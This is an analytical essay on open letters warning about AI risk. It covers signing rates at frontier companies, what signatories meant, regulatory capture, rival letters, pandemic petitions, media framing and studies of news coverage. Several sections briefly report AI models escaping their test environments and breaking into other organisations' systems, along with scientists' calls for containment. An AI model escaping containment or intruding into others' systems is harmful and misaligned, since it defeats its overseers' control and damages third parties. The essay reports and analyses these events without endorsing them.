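This factor is the number of independent researchers who would do equally well. For 1,000 researchers and a correlation r of 0.1, it is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. For 100 researchers it is 9.2, so the next 900 names together add less than one independent opinion. However many people join, the number never exceeds 1 ÷ r, which is 10 here.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in more detail in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found they tend to be "remarkably low". The formula is only a rough guide to open letters, because a signature is a yes, not a numerical estimate, and no one knows the correlation among the signatories of any AI letter. That correlation is unlikely to be near zero at frontier companies, where colleagues test the same models and read the same papers. People who find the danger absurd are also less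 likely to take a job in AI safety.

A diverse list of signatories can reduce the problem, though perhaps less than campaigners hope. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the broad coalition behind the superintelligence statement, together with its polling, created "a powerful consensus opinion" about AI's risks. Signatories from the left and the right make it harder to dismiss the statement as one party's project. But they add much less to the technical case, because a religious leader and a former member of Congress probably rely on the same few experts.

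None of this reduces the number of people who support a request. If a minister wants to know how many employees back *Pacing the Frontier*, a thousand employee signatures still count as a thousand supporters.

### Signing rates for *Pacing the Frontier*

The AI researcher Andrew Trask tried to work out what share of each company had signed by the evening of the first day. thezvi published his figures:

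| Company | Signatories | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's site for each company's name, which can also pick up companies mentioned in people's comments. akrolsmir, who copied the list on the same day, had slightly lower numbers: 533, 330 and 191. Some of the difference may come from people who signed later that evening.

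The employee numbers are less reliable. They come from LinkedIn, where people enter their own employer, so they leave out staff without a profile and include former staff who haven't updated theirs. The Google row has a worse problem because its two figures cover different groups. Google employs many times more than 10,219 people, so that figure evidently covers only Google DeepMind, its AI division, while the 199 signatories come from all over Google, including a security officer at Google Cloud. DeepMind's real signing rate was therefore probably below 1.9%, and the rate for Google as a whole was far lower.

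Even accurate totals might not measure expert opinion well, because the companies also employ recruiters and salespeople, some of whom signed. A better measure would be the share who signed among researchers who had heard of the letter. Many employees may not have heard of it on the first day, and the list kept growing afterwards.

Perfect signing rates still wouldn't reveal how many employees are worried. Anthropic's 9.8% fits at least two very different companies:

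- In the first, 20% of the staff are worried. Of these, 45% sign, as do 1% of the others.
- In the second, 80% of the staff are worried. Of these, only 12% sign, as do 1% of the others.

Anthropic's signing rate was about three times OpenAI's. Its staff may have been more worried, since the company uses its concern for safety to recruit. They may also have felt safer about signing after seeing the names of their chief executive and several co-founders. Or the organisers, who had help from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, may have had better contacts there. The rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

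Some people who supported slowing down were not among the most prominent signatories. Sam Altman is not among the OpenAI signatories thezvi highlights, but Axios reported him saying the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Others may not have signed because they were on holiday, found the text too weak, or had a rule against signing letters.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that signatories other than Dean Ball and Leo Gao also disagreed about what they were supporting. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed so that any attempt would at least be well prepared. Among the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Grace Atwood took slowing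 down to mean moving effort into safety research without doing less research overall. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Only 70 of the 1,134 first-day signatories left a comment, so we can't tell how common each view was.

### What signatories of the pause letter said they meant

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students asked signatories of the pause letter directly about their concerns (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, expecting that messages from an MIT address would get through. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They did the work for a university course, and it was not peer reviewed.

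Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe any signatory really expected one. A large majority did not foresee the catastrophes that parts of the letter described. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

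They signed anyway because they wanted to influence others, in some cases the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. Perilli doubted that people with a chance to build the first human-level AI would let a group of researchers stop them.

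Others hoped to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. John Edwards of Aston Business School doubted this would work, because he thought governments mostly saw technology as a source of tax revenue.

The third audience was the public. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names on the list to attract attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, would have been satisfied with a letter that drew attention to the risks, even if it did not lead to a pause.

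The respondents' fears were just as varied. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Several worried about misinformation, fraud or people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and others about the power of a few companies or the treatment of the low-paid workers who label training data. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the few who worried mainly about extinction. He thought that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. Perilli, by contrast, didn't want OpenAI to stop its work, but he did want outsiders to be able to examine its training data and methods. A reader who has only the list of signatories can't tell that the two men wanted different things.

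Struckman and Kupiec report that every signatory they heard from thought AI development was moving too fast, and that none would leave AI entirely to the free market. In this sample, a signature reliably indicated unease about the speed of development but was a poor indicator of belief in extinction from AI. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he had signed because he agreed with it on average.

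These results may not hold for the tens of thousands of other signatories. The students chose early signatories, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally, and only about a quarter of the people they contacted responded. Signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The students also write "most" or "several" instead of giving numbers. They let interviewees approve how they were quoted, which guards against misquotation but may have softened some remarks. They acknowledge the sampling bias and note that they heard only from people who had signed.

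### Experts whose names appeared in the footnotes

The pause letter also drew authority from people who had not signed it. The Future of Life Institute cited 12 pieces of research in the letter, and four experts whose work it used expressed concern, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper on the dangers of large language models, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" and objected that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters.

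Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut took existential risk seriously but rejected the letter's account of where it came from. In the work that the institute cited, she had argued that present-day AI could already affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other threats to human existence. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

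Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that by citing people, the institute claimed only that "they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That is the normal convention in academic writing, but many readers of an open letter aren't academics and could easily take a footnote as a sign of support. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the institute had also cited, did stand by the letter, so readers can't infer either support or opposition from a citation.

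### Are the companies protecting themselves?

Critics suspect that frontier companies issue warnings to gain publicity or capture regulators. The Next Web says critics see every safety letter from a large AI company as an attempt to keep smaller rivals out, but calls this "a charge, not a proven motive".

In 2023 the suspicion fell on Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter in the same month that he registered his own AI company. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while others caught up. Tegmark told Reuters it was "quite hilarious" to suggest that Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. Tegmark's account does not explain why Musk signed. It does clear the drafters of taking instructions from him, although his foundation was a major donor to the institute.

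Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the companies behind *Pacing the Frontier* of bad faith. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted by The Next Web. The usual reply is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma: they would all be better off if they all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. If one company stops alone, it loses customers and staff while its rivals build the same systems a little later. So a company can sincerely want a binding agreement and still race until there is one.

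That reply only excuses the companies from stopping alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, argues in thezvi that the companies are massively underinvesting in safety. He thinks that moving more people and computers to safety work would benefit each company even if no competitor followed.

The regulatory capture theory also fits this letter less well than critics suggest. The signatories proposed no licence or test that would burden small firms, and they asked for ways to slow frontier development, which is their own business. In the two months before the letter, according to Fortune, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. US officials had also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the companies knew how government control could hurt their business. But these events also gave them a new selfish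 reason to sign, because a business that receives sudden orders under unclear rules may well prefer an orderly international process.

A public warning can't settle the matter, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both issue it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Other evidence would be more useful:

- **Who would carry the burden.** Rules that apply only to the very largest training runs mostly affect the companies proposing them, while an expensive licence for every developer would mostly hurt small ones.
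- **What the companies ask for in private.** If their lobbyists try to weaken the same measures that their executives praise in public, the praise was probably for show.
- **Whether support survives a change in position.** A company that is behind gains from a pause that lets it catch up, and a leader gains from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Steady support through both is hard to explain as self-interest.
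- **What they give up before a law requires it.** A cynical company has little reason to delay a profitable product if its rivals will not do the same.

Motives can also be mixed, and they can differ between a company and its staff. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* while saying he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", in a comment that akrolsmir copied. A selfish motive also doesn't make a warning false. A locksmith profits from warning people about burglars, but people should still check the warning against the crime figures.

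### Letters against letters

People who find the warnings exaggerated have also gathered signatures. In July 2023 the British Computer Society, the UK's chartered body for people who work in IT, published an open letter that described AI as a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, which showed that not everyone in computing agreed with the extinction statement published two months earlier.

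The letter is weaker evidence of how many people disagreed. The society has tens of thousands of members, so the letter's organisers, like those of the warnings, heard from a small minority of the people they might have reached. Few IT professionals risk anything by calling AI a force for good, and someone could have signed out of general optimism without having considered extinction. Anyone who discounts low-risk signatures on warnings should also discount them on reassurances.

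The open-weights letter of 24 July 2026 is a different kind of list because companies signed it. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft led the effort and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, somewhat later, OpenAI. They argued that closed models are not automatically safe, because intruders can break into them and outsiders can't see how they fail. They said that if a few companies control the best models, each becomes a single point of failure, whereas many independent researchers can find and repair the flaws in an open model. They also defended distillation, which is training one model on another's output.

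Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Dario Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A reader who saw only the list of signatories might have guessed that Anthropic wanted open-weight models banned.

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared four days after the open-weights letter, but the two letters addressed different questions and had different kinds of signatories. In the open-weights letter, companies wrote about who should be able to obtain a model, while in *Pacing the Frontier*, employees wrote about how fast AI research should become automated. The Next Web blurred these differences when it saw "opposite instincts" in the letters and wrote that many of the same firms now wanted brakes. Meta supported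 open weights as a company, but the 62 Meta employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day spoke for themselves. OpenAI could support both letters without contradicting itself. The two positions are still in tension in practice, because powerful open models would make a slowdown harder to enforce, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The signatories of the open-weights letter also had financial interests. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, so all three profit when many businesses run their own models. Their case for openness may be right, but their signatures are weak evidence for it.

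### Two lists from the pandemic

Scientists who disagreed about covid-19 had already circulated rival statements for signature. In October 2020, before vaccines were available, the Great Barrington Declaration proposed that most people return to normal life and become immune through infection, while society protected those at highest risk. The John Snow Memorandum rejected this and argued for suppressing the virus. Both gathered thousands of signatures.

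Ioannidis (2022), in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*, examined whether the declaration was a minority view among experts, as many people assumed. He compared the key signatories of the two texts by how often other scientists had cited them, adjusting for co-authors and the order of names. By this measure, 21 of the declaration's 47 key signatories (about 45%) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (about 44%) were among the most-cited scientists. The memorandum's signatories had a much larger following on Twitter, which Ioannidis suggested might have made their view look dominant.

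He measured the difference with the Kardashian index, which is a scientist's number of Twitter followers divided by 43.3 × C^0.32, where C is their number of citations. The formula predicts about 825 followers for a scientist with 10,000 citations, so one with 82,500 followers would have an index of 100. The American Institute for Economic Research, which had hosted the meeting that produced the declaration, welcomed the result. It concluded that the memorandum's signatories owed their greater influence on the public debate to their Twitter followers.

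In a scathing blog post, the surgeon David Gorski, writing as Orac (2022), pointed out that the index had begun as a joke about scientists' obsession with citation counts, and complained that neither Ioannidis nor the journal's reviewers had noticed. Michael Rigby objected in the journal that citations and Twitter activity do not measure scientific quality or influence on policy. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), replied to the critics that the paper was itself satire and that its analysis "was supposed to be fatally flawed", though the post's date, 1 April, suggests that this defence was also a joke.

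The comparison would have failed even with a better index, because lists of signatories can't show which view is in the minority. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 specialists favour one policy and 100 favour another, and each side publishes a letter signed by 40 distinguished specialists. A reader who sees two equally impressive lists may conclude that the profession is evenly split, although it is split nine to one and 920 specialists signed neither letter. Only a survey of the whole group could show how the profession is divided. Anyone who compares the British Computer Society's letter with the extinction statement faces the same problem.

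Ioannidis signed neither text. The month the declaration appeared, he argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020) that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth. Gorski, one of his harshest critics, conceded in Respectful Insolence (2024) that Ioannidis had refused to sign the declaration, but added that disagreement with its premise was not the reason. His missing signature was therefore not a sign of opposition.

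## How the news selects and frames warnings about AI

Most people learn about an open letter from a headline and perhaps a few paragraphs of a news story rather than by reading it. By then, an editor has decided that the letter is worth covering, and a reporter has decided what it is mainly about. Both decisions can change what the signatories seem to have said, even when every fact in the story is correct.

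### The parts of a frame

A frame is the choice of which aspects of an event to make prominent in a text. The political scientist Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that writers can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, judge it morally and propose a remedy. An article may not do all four, even though a single sentence can do several.

Reuters did all four in a few paragraphs on 13 October 2026, when it reported the letter in which about 400 scientists asked for better containment of AI models:

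- Problem: models capable of cyberattacks had got out of their tests and broken into other organisations' systems.
- Cause: developers had tested them in "inadequately secured" environments.
- Judgement: the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough.
- Remedy: an international body should set containment standards and keep a register of incidents.

In this frame, the fault lies with the people who set up the tests. If the reporter had described the same break-ins as cunning models outwitting their makers, the models would have seemed to be the cause, and a better-secured test would have seemed a weak remedy.

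Entman's scheme helps describe a text, but it can't show whether readers accept the frame. It also applies only to events that somebody has already chosen to report.

### What makes a warning news

In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge asked why some foreign events reached Norwegian newspapers and others did not. They listed features that make an event more likely to become news, including surprise, bad consequences and the involvement of powerful people. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill's 2017 version of the list also includes conflict, celebrity and exclusive access, and a warning about AI can have all of these features.

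The influence of famous names is the easiest to see. Nichols's headline for the Canadian site BetaKit named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio before mentioning the 400 scientists they had joined. It did not mention David Lie, who explained in the article why the group had drafted the letter. Nichols also counted nearly 70 Canadians among the signatories, which made an international letter partly a local story. Likewise, Axios' *1,200 AI workers call for a slowdown* (2026) told Seattle readers that *Pacing the Frontier* mattered to their region because Microsoft, Amazon and thousands of AI workers are there.

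A famous person's signature loses some of its news value each time they sign another statement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, a report on a call for international limits on AI, listed Hinton and Bengio among "the usual suspects" before naming two former presidents, a former prime minister and the actor Stephen Fry. Organisers who want coverage therefore have a reason to look for unlikely signatories, even if they know nothing about AI.

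Insiders who criticise their employers give reporters both surprise and conflict. People expect a campaigner to warn about AI, but not someone whose shares depend on it. Jacob Coxon's resignation offered surprise and conflict, along with an exclusive interview. *Pacing the Frontier* offered less of either than the coverage suggested. Axios presented the letter as a sign that insiders were taking over a cause once led by sceptics, but also reported Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. If so, any OpenAI employees who signed it were not rebelling against their company. The agreement between competitors was more surprising, and the head of a watchdog group described it to Fortune as "striking".

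News selection can make alarm seem to grow when it hasn't, even if every report is accurate. Ten well-known researchers might become much more worried about AI in the same month that ten others become much less worried. If editors report on five of the first group and one of the second, readers will think the profession is growing more alarmed, although its average opinion has not changed.

### A request for tools becomes a call to slow down

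The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools for a possible later slowdown, not an immediate one. Four reports from the first days show how easily a headline can lose that distinction: Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*; Dom's *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry*; Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026); and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

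| Report | The request in the headline | Distinction kept? | The request in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, CNN | A slowdown in AI development | No | First a slower pace, then, in the second paragraph, tools |
| Dom, Euronews | That governments "decelerate" the industry | No | Steps to "deliberately pace" AI, then tools |
| Nolan, Fortune | Help with "building an AI slowdown plan" | Yes | Tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary" |
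| SiliconANGLE | New tools that can slow automated development | Yes | Government help with developing the tools |

The first sentence of CNN's article repeated the headline's mistake, though readers who continued could correct it. Someone who stopped there would have concluded that more than a thousand insiders thought AI was already moving too fast. Nolan guarded against this misreading by writing that the statement "does not ask any company to slow down at the moment". She also quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause".

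Euronews put "decelerate" in quotation marks, although the word does not appear in the letter. Dom also presented the letter as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, but the signatories wrote about the automation of AI research and never mentioned the break-in. The break-in probably persuaded some people to sign, but the headline's phrase "after models broke loose" made a letter about what might happen look like a reaction to that event.

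CNN had some basis for describing the request as one to slow AI down. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and there would be little point in building a way to slow AI that nobody ever meant to use. "Slow" is also easier to understand than "pace", which is an odd verb that means little to readers who haven't followed the subject. A headline can use the plainer word and stay accurate. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) had a second headline about "a way to slow AI down", in which "a way to" makes clear that the staff were asking for the option.

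Errors of this sort spread when other outlets reuse a story. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried CNN's report and headline to viewers in North Carolina. In Florida, WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) made the same mistake in different words. The mistake also appears in the title of *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The entry's AI-generated summary correctly describes a request for mechanisms to control the pace, but anyone who reads only the title will be misled.

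The outlets that kept the distinction mostly write for business or technology readers, while those that lost it mostly serve a general audience. A handful of headlines is too few to establish a pattern, though it would make sense for specialist reporters to notice a difference their readers care about.

Headlines can also make a request sound milder than it was. In October 2025 the signatories of the superintelligence statement called for a prohibition, but Euronews ran the headline *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown* (Davies, 2025). The word "suspension" in SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) was closer, since the signatories would lift the ban if two conditions were met. But the headline referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches people, while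 the signatories wanted to ban AI that surpasses them.

In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies asked for whistleblower protections. Axios' *Open letters won't slow the AI juggernaut* called their letter the latest "seeking to slow the runaway train of AI development" and predicted it would fail. Journalists thus described a request for legal protection, a request for tools and a demand for a ban as three attempts to slow AI. A reader who saw only these headlines would think that worried experts had been asking for the same thing for years.

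### One letter, two headlines

The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026 contained several requests, and news outlets led with different ones. bdnews24, a Bangladeshi site, ran the Reuters story under a headline about researchers who wanted an international body to enforce safety standards. The next day, Futurism ran an article by Landymore under a headline in which the "Godfathers of AI" called models "so out of control" that they had to be disconnected "for the Safety of Us All".

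Someone who read only the first headline would think the scientists were proposing an institution. They would learn that several hundred researchers saw a gap in regulation, but not what had frightened them. They might also expect the institution to have more power than the article describes, because the headline mentions enforcement, while the article mentions only setting standards and keeping a register.

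In the sentence that Landymore quotes in Futurism, the scientists recommended airgapping as one way to contain "cyber-capable AI models" in the short term. The headline left out the limit to cyber-capable models, presented the models themselves, rather than badly secured tests, as the cause, and mentioned only two of about 400 signatories. A reader would think that two famous inventors were raising an emergency because AI models in general had escaped control and endangered everyone.

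The demand for disconnection that Futurism reported came from the letter itself. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) also led with it, and it was arguably the most newsworthy part of the letter because it was concrete and the scientists wanted it done immediately. Futurism's article was also much calmer than its alarming headline. Landymore began with the international body, crediting Reuters for the news, and quoted the passage on airgapping in full. Readers who finished both articles would have disagreed far less about the letter than readers who saw only the headlines.

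The articles also gave the letter different context. Reuters placed it in a debate about regulation, mentioning the voluntary accord that six companies had signed at the White House and quoting the European Union's technology chief, who thought the EU's existing AI law was sufficient. Landymore placed it in a story about rogue machines, with 1,000 OpenAI agents using online message boards to communicate with one another. Nichols connected it to a proposal by Canada's AI minister for an international "technology stability board". All of these facts are relevant, but readers will have different ideas of which issue the letter belongs to, depending on which facts they see.

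### What thousands of articles show

Researchers who do content analysis try to avoid cherry-picking headlines by collecting many articles and sorting them by fixed rules. Two such studies from 2025 examined coverage of AI risks in English-language news between January 2022 and October 2024.

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles from six countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported harmful effects of AI and summarise each effect. This left 12,385 articles describing 36,793 effects, which the model sorted into seven categories of risk. The model achieved an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 effects that the researchers had sorted by hand.

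The F1 score combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of items a model puts in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging there that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the human coders, so 0.90 is good. The percentages for the three categories below are shares of each country's articles about harmful effects, and one article can count in several categories.

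| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Allaham and colleagues emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include inequality and economic disruption, but these were the most covered risks only in South Africa and the United States. In the other four countries, journalists wrote more often about malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. American outlets supplied 7,893 of the 12,385 articles, about 64%, so a total for all six countries mostly reflects the American press.

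The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of the articles from right-biased outlets and 36.2% of those from left-biased ones. Right-biased outlets worried that government or technology companies would "make AI woke", while left-biased outlets worried that AI would spread far-right propaganda. The researchers worked from GPT-4o's summaries of the articles, so some of the political wording may be the model's rather than the journalists'.

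This study's misuse and safety-failure categories do not isolate existential risk. The safety category includes extinction, but also chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. The same team measured existential risk separately in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 27 countries and 16,312 articles about harmful effects. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, compared with 50.6% for societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination.

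That is about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of the 42,853 articles on AI that the team collected before removing those that reported no harmful effects. The share was higher in right-biased outlets (9.1%) than in left-biased ones (6.8%), and Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional shares, at 9.0%.

The sorting was less reliable in this study. Two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly when they coded 1,060 effects by hand, but GPT-4o's average F1 score against their codes was only 0.60. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which its recall was at least 0.70, though its precision in some of these was in the low to mid 0.60s. False positives and missed cases partly cancel out in a total. If precision were 0.65 and recall 0.70 for existential risk, a count of 1,180 would correspond to about 1,100 real cases (1,180 × 0.65 ÷ 0.70). The overall share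 of 7% is probably about right, but the small differences between regions and political groups are less certain.

Both studies also leave out most paywalled articles, because the software couldn't read them. They end almost two years before the staff letter and Coxon's resignation, so they describe the press before the surge of 2026.

### Four complaints about the press

Article counts up to October 2024 give little support to the most common complaint, that journalists overplay existential risk. Articles in the 27-country sample mentioned job losses, deception and discrimination far more often than extinction. But a count gives a front-page story the same weight as a passing mention. Both teams of coders also looked at the content of articles and not at how alarming their headlines were, so they would have missed the alarm in Futurism's headline on the scientists' letter. Even a correct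 count can't show whether 7% is too much or too little, because there is no agreed figure for how much coverage existential risk deserves.

In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into dangers. For example, a company might announce that its software will soon do the work of every lawyer, and a critic might warn that every lawyer will soon be unemployed. Both assume, without checking, that the software works as advertised. The idea applies to immediate harms as much as to extinction. Economic risks, which include many predictions about jobs, appeared in about a quarter of the articles in the 27-country study, and some of those predictions probably began as sales claims.

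Reports on *Pacing the Frontier* show how company claims get into coverage of warnings. SiliconANGLE cited two company announcements as evidence for the signatories' concern about automated research, one from OpenAI about a model that had made its own chips run faster and one from Anthropic about an agent that did safety research. Axios based its headline on the prisoner's dilemma, which the companies also use to explain why none of them stops alone. In September, an Axios article reported both a warning by OpenAI's chief scientist and the "generational leap" that people were hailing in the company's new model.

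Repeating a company's claim isn't always hype, however, because the claim may be true. The best check is evidence from someone outside the company. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had reported the break-in by OpenAI's agents to law enforcement before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. A journalist who wrote about those agents was therefore not relying on OpenAI's word that they were dangerous.

The two studies by Allaham and colleagues can't show whether Vinsel's complaint is right, because neither recorded whom journalists quoted or whether they checked what they were told. The best-known figures come from an older study. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry,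 almost twice as many as from universities. These figures support Vinsel's complaint as of 2018. Since then, company employees have become some of the loudest critics of their own industry, so a large share of industry sources would no longer show that the coverage was favourable.

Other critics accuse the press of false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or most experts support one. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, made the charge famous. It found that about half of the articles sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, even though scientists had largely settled the question. But AI researchers have not settled how likely a catastrophe is, so a reporter who quotes both a worried expert and a sceptic is describing a real disagreement.

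A balanced report can still mislead when the sceptic it quotes is answering a different question. Reuters ended its report on the scientists' letter with Yann LeCun, who had not signed it and who saw the incidents as engineering failures. That view is compatible with better containment, but a reader could think he had rejected the proposal. No recent study has coded which sources are quoted against each other, so nobody knows how common this is.

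The last complaint is that journalists ignored the danger for too long. But they reported Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings in 2014, and Allaham and colleagues cite several studies that found sharp growth in AI coverage well before 2022. One sample also contained over a thousand articles on existential risk. The complaint is more plausible if it means that journalists didn't take the danger seriously enough. In 2024 Axios treated an insiders' letter as a futile gesture, and two years later it wrote that momentum for a pause or pacing mechanism had reached "a historic tipping point". Much had changed in between, so the change of tone may show that reporters responded to evidence. It would also fit with reporters starting to take a warning seriously once powerful people repeat it.

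### "Godfathers" and "doomers"

Journalists often call Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the "godfathers of AI" because of their early work on neural networks. The label lets readers see quickly why the three deserve attention. Designing neural networks and predicting their effects on society are different skills, but the label suggests that whoever created a technology knows best what will become of it. It also suggests that the three agree. A headline about what the "godfathers" say leaves out LeCun's disagreement, though Landymore did note in the article that one of them was an exception.

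"Doomer", by contrast, describes a speaker's temperament rather than their argument. It covers both someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who thinks it nearly certain, and it doesn't indicate what either wants done. The label fits some people who sign warnings very badly. The OpenAI employee viemccoy, quoted in thezvi, signed *Pacing the Frontier* while looking forward to a galaxy that people would share with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences".

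There is little evidence about how these labels affect readers. The content analyses did not count them, and no published experiment appears to have given people the same warning about AI under different labels. "Godfather" may make a warning more believable, or readers may have seen it so often that they no longer notice it. "Doomer" may discredit a speaker, but some people who worry about AI jokingly call themselves doomers, and their readers may not take the word as an insult.

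## What warnings do to the people who read them

Researchers know more about how people react to the content of a warning than about how they react to words such as "doomer". The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people different texts to read, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

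### Extinction headlines and everyday worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes readers worry less about the harm AI does now. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey site, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

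Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across subjects, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant the impact would be if they happened.

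The headlines about existential threats raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
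|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

P is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real difference. These values are adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without adjustment, three or four of 69 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

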